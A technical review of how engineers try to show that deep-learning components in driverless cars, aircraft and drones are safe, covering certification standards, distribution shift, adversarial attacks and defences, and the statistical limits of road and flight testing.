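# Robustness, Explainability and Verifiable Safety of Deep Learning in High-Stakes Autonomous Systems

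## What does it mean to show that an autonomous system is safe?

Autonomous systems are machines that choose and carry out physical actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, undersea survey vehicles and some weapons. Where an error can injure or kill, someone has to show in advance that the machine will behave acceptably. Engineers have an established way to do this for conventional software, but many autonomous systems now rely on deep learning, in which a computer works out a program's numbers from examples, and much of the established approach does not carry over. Research on the robustness, explainability and verification of deep networks is largely an attempt to find what can replace it.

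*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly inside the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Showing that a system is safe therefore doesn't require showing that nothing can go wrong. A structured argument that supplies those grounds, together with its evidence, is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim concerns safety. For an autonomous machine, the scope is its operational design domain, which is the stated set of places, weather, speeds and tasks for which its makers argue that it is safe. A safety case for a delivery drone over farmland in daylight does not show that the same drone is safe over a city at night.

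### Deep networks and where they sit

A deep network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers. In the standard definition, given in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and f is a simple fixed function. A common choice for f, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of each layer becomes the input of the next. In a network that processes camera images, the input is the brightness of each pixel, and the output might be a score for "pedestrian" and another for "cyclist".

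Bollig works through a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, three values in the middle and one output. When its nine weights are all 1, −1 or 0, it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which a line of algebra shows is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. The output is still close to the larger input for 3 and 2 (3.049), 4 and 9 (9.026), and 4 and 93 (92.79). For −5 and −3, however, all three middle values are negative, ReLU turns them into zeros, and the output is 0.07, although the larger input is −3. There was no sign of this failure in the three earlier results, and real networks can have millions of weights.

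A learning algorithm sets those weights during training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the usual procedure in its guidance of March 2024. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, a cost function measures the gap between the network's outputs and those answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to narrow it. In symbols, the aim is to find weights w that make the average of L(f_w(x), y) small, where x is an example, y its label and L the cost. (In reinforcement learning, rewards for the effects of actions take the place of labels.) Developers then measure performance on a separate test set. The result depends partly on chance. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training twice on the same data may produce different weights, and that two networks with similar behaviour may differ greatly internally.

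Training lowers the average loss over the collected examples, so a low loss is evidence of how the network performs in conditions like those in which the examples were collected. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the conditions of use. Staying inside the operational design domain does not rule out such a shift. EASA uses "novelty" for data that fits every listed parameter of the domain but belongs outside it because the list omitted a parameter that mattered. For example, a drone's domain may specify limits for light, wind and height but omit snow on the ground.

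Engineers usually divide an autonomous machine's work into perception (detecting what is around it), planning (deciding where to go) and control (moving the rudder or wheels). Neural networks can do any of these. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), from the US military's research agency, describes a ground vehicle in which a learned component sorted laser-scanner points into ground and not-ground so that the vehicle could find obstacles, and an undersea vehicle that used learning for both perception and control. In the most extreme case, an end-to-end design, one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, with no separate lane detector or path planner.

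### How engineers show that ordinary software is safe

Civil aviation uses one of the strictest versions of the conventional method, a standard called DO-178C, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes. Software falls into one of five levels, A to E, according to what its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At that level, developers write requirements for the whole system, refine them into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and only then write the code. They keep a record that links each item to the ones above and below it.

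One requirement for an aircraft's software might be that a warning shall sound when the aircraft descends below a certain height with its wheels up. This is a specification, a statement exact enough to check. An inspector can trace it to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise them, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly.

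Coverage testing tools record which parts of the code ran during the tests. A part that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Engineers also prove mathematically that some software meets its specification. Under ISO 26262, a comparable standard for road vehicles, engineers start from hazards and derive safety goals and requirements from them. The standard lists 75 software techniques for the steps that follow.

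*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the aviation target for a function such as flight control as a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous operation. It also reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Software that correctly implements a mistaken requirement has not failed in this sense, so the record is much stronger evidence that certified code meets its requirements than that the requirements are right.

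### Where the method breaks

Suppose a car is required to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Salay and colleagues grant that developers can still state this requirement and trace it to the hazard behind it. But the car must also recognize pedestrians, and they ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Following an earlier paper by Spanfelner and co-authors, they suggest that a complete specification may be impossible to write. People understand such categories partly through examples and can put only some of what they know into rules. Those partial rules can still help. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall would filter out some false alarms. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats, and adds that anyone who could write the definition down would probably not need a network.

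So developers supply pictures, and the training set serves as the missing specification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator, is a careful example. It traces the requirements for the learned component to requirements on the data, under headings such as "complete" and "balanced", where an aviation team would trace them to code. "Pedestrian" then means, in effect, the figures in the simulator's catalogue: men and women in casual or business-casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. The catalogue includes no girls and nobody in a wheelchair. This is reasonable for a demonstration confined to a simulator, because the system encounters no pedestrians from outside the catalogue.

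No complete list exists of what a vehicle may meet on a street. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448, a standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction, in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the walkers in the training data. The algorithms learned from that data that pedestrians are slow. No engineer wrote this rule, so no reviewer could have found it by reading the requirements.

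The later steps fail as well. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe that a network's weights mean nothing to a human reader, which limits how directly a requirement can be traced to what implements it. The code multiplies and adds, and no line corresponds to "pedestrian"; much the same code would run a network that recognised cats. Coverage is also weaker evidence, since a single test case can reach 100 percent. In Bollig's small network, the inputs 3 and 2 exercise every multiplication and addition, yet the network still gives the wrong answer for −5 and −3.

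Zietsman partly blames non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That is true of chatbots, which choose their words partly at random, but it is a poor description of a typical perception network with frozen weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of learned systems "are neither random nor unpredictable". Zietsman also quotes a better explanation from an earlier EASA study, that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. An engineer who repeats a test on a frozen network will get the same result every time, but this gives her no reason to believe that a slightly different input will produce a similar result.

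The design determines how much of the machine this affects. If a network only detects obstacles and conventional code does everything else, that code can still go through the ordinary process. An end-to-end design has no separate parts to examine, and Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

Regulators acknowledge this gap. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through a flow-down of requirements. It proposes "learning assurance", which shifts scrutiny to the data and the training process. In its 2024 guidance, the agency said it would at first accept no learned components at the two highest levels of criticality. In June EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. The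 US Federal Aviation Administration has worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes, a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. According to a literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

### Robustness, explainability and verifiability

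People often use the word "trustworthy" for robustness, explainability and verifiable safety without distinguishing between them. A drone whose only rule is never to come within ten metres of a person can illustrate the differences. It uses a neural network to find people in the camera image and a conventional planner to choose its path.

Robustness means keeping correct behaviour when inputs differ from those seen in training, whether by chance or by an opponent's design. A robust drone would still keep its distance from a person who is holding an umbrella, lying down, or wearing a jacket with a pattern designed to fool the detector. Part of robustness can be stated exactly, as what EASA calls stability of the model: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, meaning that a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Stability does not guarantee correctness, because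 a detector that reported "nobody" for every image would satisfy the inequality for any δ and ε.

Now suppose the drone has come within four metres of a walker, and an investigator wants to know why. This question concerns explainability, which EASA defines as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. The relevant information depends on who is asking. The investigator may want to know which parts of the image led to the output, while the operator needs to know, in time to act, whether to take over.

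A rule is verifiable if someone can state it exactly and show that it holds for every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody has tested. The drone's rule as a whole is hard to verify because it contains the word "person", which is hard to define exactly. But engineers could well prove part of it, namely that whenever the detector reports a person within ten metres, the planner commands no movement towards that position.

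The proof would still hold if the detector missed the woman with the umbrella, and the drone would fly straight at her while meeting its verified specification. A detector can also be robust without being explainable or verified. It might perform well over thousands of flights in all weathers and still leave the investigator with a million weights, no explanation of any one decision and no proof of anything. If the makers replaced the network with a rule that treats every warm object more than a metre tall as a person, anybody could explain what the drone did, but the rule would not protect a crouching child.

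The properties help one another. Stability under small changes is, as Bollig notes, one of the properties of an image classifier that can be stated mathematically, so it is a natural target for proof. A good explanation may also lead an engineer to a weakness that tests had missed. But evidence for one property is not evidence for the others, and when the danger lies in the detector, a proof about something else does not show that the system is safe.

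### Repair, fallback and DARPA's diagnosis

When engineers find a defect in ordinary software, they edit the faulty lines, and the trace records show which requirements and tests the edit touches. DARPA's *ANSR*, the web page of the agency's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, reports that better tools, including formal methods and simulation, have sped up the discovery of defects in learned systems. Repair, however, "remains limited to retraining", which may neither remove the defect nor make the system generalise better. If the drone misses people with umbrellas, its makers can add pictures of umbrellas and train again. The new network may handle umbrellas, or only those that resemble the new pictures. Because retraining may change any of the weights, the makers also have to check again what the old network did well. Salay and colleagues had already named this instability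 as an obstacle to reusing earlier safety assessments.

The alternative is runtime assurance, which leaves the network unchanged and adds a monitor. When the machine is about to break a limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller, whose response is called the fallback. In trials that DARPA reported in January 2020, an aircraft stopped while taxiing when something obscured its camera, and waited until it could safely continue. This is the right response if it is rarely needed. On its ANSR page, DARPA accepts that this architecture keeps operations safe, but argues that a brittle network will trigger the fallback so often that the machine cannot accomplish its mission.

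The funder's page states a problem to justify a research programme. It gives no failure rates, counts of fallbacks or comparisons of networks before and after retraining. It presents its proposed solution, combining learning with explicit symbolic reasoning, as a hypothesis. The point about retraining follows fairly directly from how training works. The point about fallback will be true of some machines in some surroundings and false of others, depending on how often the monitor steps in and how much intervention the mission can tolerate.

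## Why do networks that pass their tests fail on slightly different inputs?

How often a fallback has to take over depends on how often the network errs in use. A test set gives a good estimate of that error rate only if the inputs in use closely resemble the test inputs, and networks can fail even on inputs that look nearly the same to a person. Failures commonly occur because conditions change, so that a feature that predicted the right answer during training no longer does, or because an attacker deliberately makes many tiny changes to the input that together have a large effect.

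### When a useful clue stops working

In a hypothetical example, engineers train a drone's person detector on pictures taken on sunny days. Half the pictures contain a person. Checking for the outline of a body would give the right answer for 85 percent of all the pictures, and checking for a long shadow on the ground would give it for 95 percent. The average loss does not distinguish a clue that will still work in other weather from one that needs sun, so the network can learn to use only the shadow and still score 95 percent on test pictures from the same days. Under thick cloud, people cast no shadow. The detector then always reports "nobody", so it misses every person and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

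Slow movement was a clue of the same kind in the ISO 21448 example, and it failed when the skateboarder arrived.

A distribution shift means that developers measure the average of L(f_w(x), y) over one distribution, P, while safety depends on its average over another, Q. More test pictures from P give a more precise estimate of the average over P, but they do not show how far Q differs from P.

A network's accuracy can differ greatly between bright and dark images. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split a set of Boeing's images into bright and dark groups.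 TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones.

TaxiNet also made a different kind of error on dark images. The researchers sorted positions and headings into a few categories. For bright images of an aircraft on the line and pointing along it, TaxiNet chose the right category 964 times and one particular wrong heading 44 times. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. A controller can often average out errors on both sides of the true value, but errors mostly on one side will steer the aircraft off the line.

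Watson and colleagues then put the error rates into a mathematical model of the whole control loop, including the network, the controller and the aircraft's motion. They calculated the chance of straying too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 time steps, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that the aircraft began on the line and pointing along it. In the worst case, the probability of straying was 0.030 when both stretches were bright, 0.323 when a bright stretch was followed by a dark one, and 0.551 when both were dark. Pooling all the images regardless of lighting gave 0.307, which is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

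These probabilities come from a simplified model, not from taxiing aircraft, and the accuracy figures aren't detailed enough to identify which feature failed in poor light. But the results do show that an overall accuracy figure can mask poor accuracy in the condition that matters most.

### How tiny changes add up

Deliberate attacks exploit a different weakness, and a little arithmetic is enough to show it. Many image networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Put each number on a scale from 0 to 1, and imagine a network that only multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

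s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n

A high score s means "pedestrian". In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, lowers the score if the value goes down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.

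In many classifiers the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a drop of 5.9 lowers the confidence that there is a pedestrian from 95 percent to 5 percent, even though a person comparing the original picture with the slightly altered one would see no difference.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each value moves up or down by chance, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here it is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than the worst case. A developer could test the imaginary network on thousands of noisy pictures and never come near the harmful one. The worst case is also smaller when the network has fewer inputs. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and with the same weights the worst change would shift its score by only 0.03.

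If each input value changes by at most ε, a weighted sum of the inputs can shift by as much as ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|). The output of a deep network built with ReLU is also a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, as long as no value inside the network crosses zero. The effective weights are the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Training already computes gradients with respect to the network's weights to adjust them, and an attacker can find the most harmful direction by applying the same calculation to the pixels.

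An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network get it wrong. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) traces their discovery to two conference papers from 2014 and 2015, the second of which proposed essentially the linear explanation above. Those papers established that the weakness exists, and researchers now study how much of it training can remove and with what trade-offs.

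### Adversarial training and its price

The most common defence is to make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to answer them correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give the standard formula for this adversarial training, which in the notation used here is:

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

At each training step, the algorithm starts with the inner part of the formula, searching for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on a training image x under the current weights w. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Because the new weights have different weak points, the algorithm has to search again at every step, which makes training much slower.

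The search rarely finds the true maximum. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change larger than ε. A stronger attack may find a change that those steps missed, so researchers usually test the finished network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A correct answer under AutoAttack means only that these four attacks failed, whereas certified accuracy counts only answers proven to withstand every attack of the stated size.

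Training on random noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but it is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets, measuring both accuracy under deliberate attack and the probability that a network stays correct when the change is random. Adversarial training improved both in most cases. Methods aimed at random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against the worst case. This weaker protection is consistent with the linear example, since random noise almost never points in the worst direction.

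Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Papers on robust networks seldom report by how much, because they compare each new robust network with earlier robust ones. Bunzel's study, from July 2026, compares all 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary networks. The models classify photographs from three standard collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories of small pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of larger ones. The last column of the table compares robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, where a published figure exists.

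| Collection and largest allowed change | Robust models | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to the same architecture with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall (root of the summed squares) | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points (10 models) |
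| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points (30 models) |

The ImageNet row is the most trustworthy, because every model in it has an exact match. For about half of all the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture, and the table leaves those out. The ordinary ImageNet figures come from older training recipes, so a comparison with newer recipes would probably show a wider gap. The best ordinary model of any design reaches 91.0 percent on ImageNet, 17.9 points above the average robust model. The most robust ImageNet model in the ranking gets 78.8 percent of ordinary images right and 62.1 percent under attack. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on ordinary images rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024, the latest year the study covers.

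Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. One argument that it is unavoidable is that thousands of faint patterns in an image may each predict the right answer slightly better than chance, and a network that adds them up will be more accurate on ordinary images. But an attacker can reverse each pattern with a tiny change, so a robust network has to ignore them and lose the accuracy they added. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis that found the trade-off inherent and a 2022 paper that argued robustness and accuracy can be reconciled under a suitable definition. Surveying existing models can't settle the question.

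Engineers have to decide whether the protection is worth the loss of accuracy on normal images. Take the ImageNet averages, and suppose that an ordinary network gets 81.6 percent of normal images right and every attacked image wrong. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if opponents alter more than about 15 percent of the images. Few delivery drones will face that many attacks. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and an opponent can attack when a mistake would do the most harm.

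### Robust networks and human categories

Even perfect adversarial training would make a network's answers stable only within a small distance of images like those in its training set. But a network whose answers no longer change because of details people can't see might have learned categories more like a person's, in which case it should also perform better on unfamiliar scenes.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed. One network might label a picture a lion while the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The networks matched an individual's answer 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, no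 better than chance. The majority view of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

The coin-toss result is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the design guaranteed an average of 50 percent across the four networks. On each picture the two networks gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched any given participant, whatever that person chose. One network could still have matched people much better than the others. In a simulation, a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86 percent. None of the four stood out like this, even on pictures where all ten participants agreed.

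Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with a participant 67.3 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The more robust of these networks were no closer to human judgement than the rest.

The pictures were artificial, some of them ambiguous, and all the networks had trained against the same kind of small change, so the percentages may not hold for street scenes. Reznik and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from experiments in which images designed to steer a robust network's response also influenced people's judgements and the activity of monkeys' visual brain areas. Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to biological vision in some respects, but it doesn't give them the same boundaries between categories.

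It is therefore a doubtful remedy for a change in conditions. Halving the brightness of a mid-grey pixel changes its value by about 64/255, sixteen times the 4/255 limit used to train these ImageNet models, so a network could resist every change within that limit and still fail when the light fades at dusk.

### From a fooled detector to a fooled vehicle

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom alter the data a camera sends to a network, so the usual physical attack is a printed pattern on a sign, road or other object. Many studies count such an attack as a success if the detector gets an image wrong, but a vehicle combines many images, tracks objects over time, plans a route and moves its controls. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks and defences, stresses that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm from the whole system.

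Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with attack patterns from earlier studies and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign, then reproduced those rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. Averaged over five combinations of pattern and detector, the attacks hid the sign about 45 percent of the time, yet the car stopped properly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked mainly at distances where missing the sign didn't affect whether the car stopped. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the detectors still found the attacked sign in 90.4 percent of images. The tracker had therefore registered the sign while the car could still stop.

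Tests on commercial cars point the same way. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), much of the same team tested attacks on four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle without access to the cars' software, and in 28 of them the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car.

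The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars have detected a sign, they keep it on record until they have passed it, which protects them against attacks that hide signs. Suppose a car takes 30 images as it approaches a sign, and an attack hides the sign in each one with probability 0.9. If the images were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. But memory also makes the car more vulnerable to fake signs. Under the same assumption, an attack that makes the car detect a fake sign in only one image out of ten would succeed at least once in 30 images with a probability of about 96 percent, and the car would remember the sign. Real images taken moments apart are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but the direction of both effects is clear.

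Conventional rules can also overrule a network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patterns designed to make the car stop worked on all three. Those designed to steer it off course fooled the network in the two programs with detailed results, but the cars stayed in lane. In one of these programs, TCP, a rule compared the network's intended path with the next point on the satellite-navigation route and replaced the steering command when the two differed too much. The attack succeeded only after the researchers switched that rule off. In the other program it failed even then, probably because of the way the controller turned the planned path into steering.

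How reassuring these failures are depends on what the attacks were designed to fool. Most targeted a single detector, and their designers had not considered braking distance or tracking. When the 2023 stop-sign team designed an attack around the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that continually adjusted to the victim's movements. On 34 of 39 routes, it diverted a simulated, camera-driven car to a destination the attacker chose, while the car kept driving normally. The paper also reports high success rates against TCP, the program whose navigation rule had defeated the fixed patterns.

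Commercial drones that follow a person try to keep a constant distance from them. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), the person being followed opened an umbrella with a printed pattern, and the drone came closer than it should. The researchers flew three models ten times each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. Two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six of its ten flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight.

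Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate between about 26 and 88 percent. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, which limits the threat but also suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the umbrella. The paper also reports success rates of up to 100 percent when the attacker knows the tracking network in full. In those tests, somebody carried a research drone forward by hand until the tracked box in the image had returned to its original size. Several runs also began within the 9 metres that counted as close enough for capture. By a stricter measure, two of the patterns brought the drone to within half a metre, at every starting distance tested.

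Combining several kinds of sensor should make attacks harder, since a pattern that hides an object from a camera may leave it visible to a laser scanner. But the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combined sensors. Their survey also leaves out end-to-end designs, which may have no separate tracker or planner to catch the network's mistakes. An opponent with time and a captured machine, as in war, can also test an attack against the whole system before using it.

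A whole vehicle also gives less protection against a change in conditions than against a printed pattern. Tracking and memory work well when errors come and go, because one good image can make up for several bad ones, but darkness affects every image for as long as it lasts. The TaxiNet calculation included a controller that received a new estimate at each step, and the worst-case probability of leaving the centreline in the dark was still 0.551.

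## Can testing alone show that a network is safe enough?

A developer who cannot predict how a network will behave in the dark could test the whole vehicle by driving it in the dark and everywhere else it is meant to operate, and counting the accidents. This method needs no theory of why networks fail and works equally well for learned and conventional software, but the number of miles required makes it difficult.

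### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile driven or an hour flown, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer with a clean record wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention, 95 percent confidence, rules out every value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

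(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

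Even this is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance and would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if it had some fatal crashes. A fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars, to have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that it was any safer than human drivers. If its death rate were only 5 percent lower, it would need 215 billion miles.

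Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury could show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do, and 161 million miles could show a 20 percent improvement. Road testing can therefore settle questions about common harms and large differences long before questions about deaths.

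Testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

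Butler and Finelli also examined the obvious ways round the problem. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and to extend the line. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after the removal of one bug and on 0.08 percent after the removal of six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but the last of those would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence; for six programs the answers ran from 45,000 to 680,000 years.)

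Redundancy does not make very low failure rates easier to confirm by testing. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion hours, and testers could check each program in about 3,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can confirm independence at rates this low. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as measuring one very reliable program. Three networks trained on the same pictures are also unlikely to fail independently, because they may all lack the same examples.

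### What the count assumes

A record of n trials without a failure supports the 3/n bound only if later use resembles the test, the trials are independent and the machine stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who described the RAND calculation as assuming "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Real fleets depart from this assumption in important ways.

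Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles in dry cities without a death. Its owner then moves 1 percent of its driving to snowy roads, where, unknown to anyone, the cars kill an average of one person per million miles. That 1 percent alone adds one death per 100 million miles to the fleet's overall rate, which is as high as the overall rate for human drivers. The dry miles do not reveal this danger. To establish the same bound on the death rate for snowy roads, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles on them without a death.

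Violations of the independence assumption are harder to notice. Three hundred million miles might consist of three million trips over the same 100 miles of road, which would test those 100 miles thoroughly but would be a small sample of roads. Cars that run identical software also share its flaws. If low sun at a particular junction prevents the network from detecting pedestrians, a thousand cars that pass the junction under cloud do not test for that failure, and all of them may fail there on the first clear evening.

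Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of miles driven to zero. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, adds about 50 million miles a quarter. Even at that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for a year and a half to collect 300 million miles on one version. Developers can argue that old miles still count because the update changed very little, but this is much harder to show for a retrained network than for an edit to ordinary code.

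Some of the mileage a system has driven in one city still counts as evidence when it moves to another. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence of how it brakes for a stopped car, but weak evidence of how it handles steep hills, trams or local habits at junctions. Engineers must judge how much carries over, because the formula has no term for how similar the driving conditions are.

### What simulation and earlier evidence can add

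Simulators let engineers test dangerous events that are rare on real roads. They can stage a child running out from behind a van ten thousand times in an afternoon, varying the speed, the light and the gap each time. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Road tests could not have collected this evidence without waiting for fatal crashes to happen. But people had caused all of the reconstructed crashes, so the study could not reveal a kind of crash that only a machine would have.

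The 3/n rule also applies to simulated miles, but it bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. Applying that bound to the road assumes that the network reacts to simulated scenes as it would to real ones, which realistic images don't guarantee. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to reproduce the fog in the CARLA driving simulator with a standard formula for how fog scatters light. The formula matched the look of CARLA's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85 percent of the variation across the road area of the image. Yet their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, and they abandoned the formula. Both fogs were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would steer in real fog.

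Fast testing can succeed for systems that rarely make decisions. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that makes one decision a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, could be tested to their target in 1.3 years. A flight controller that makes ten decisions a second would take more than a million years, because the tests run no faster than the flight. A person or program must also judge whether each answer was right.

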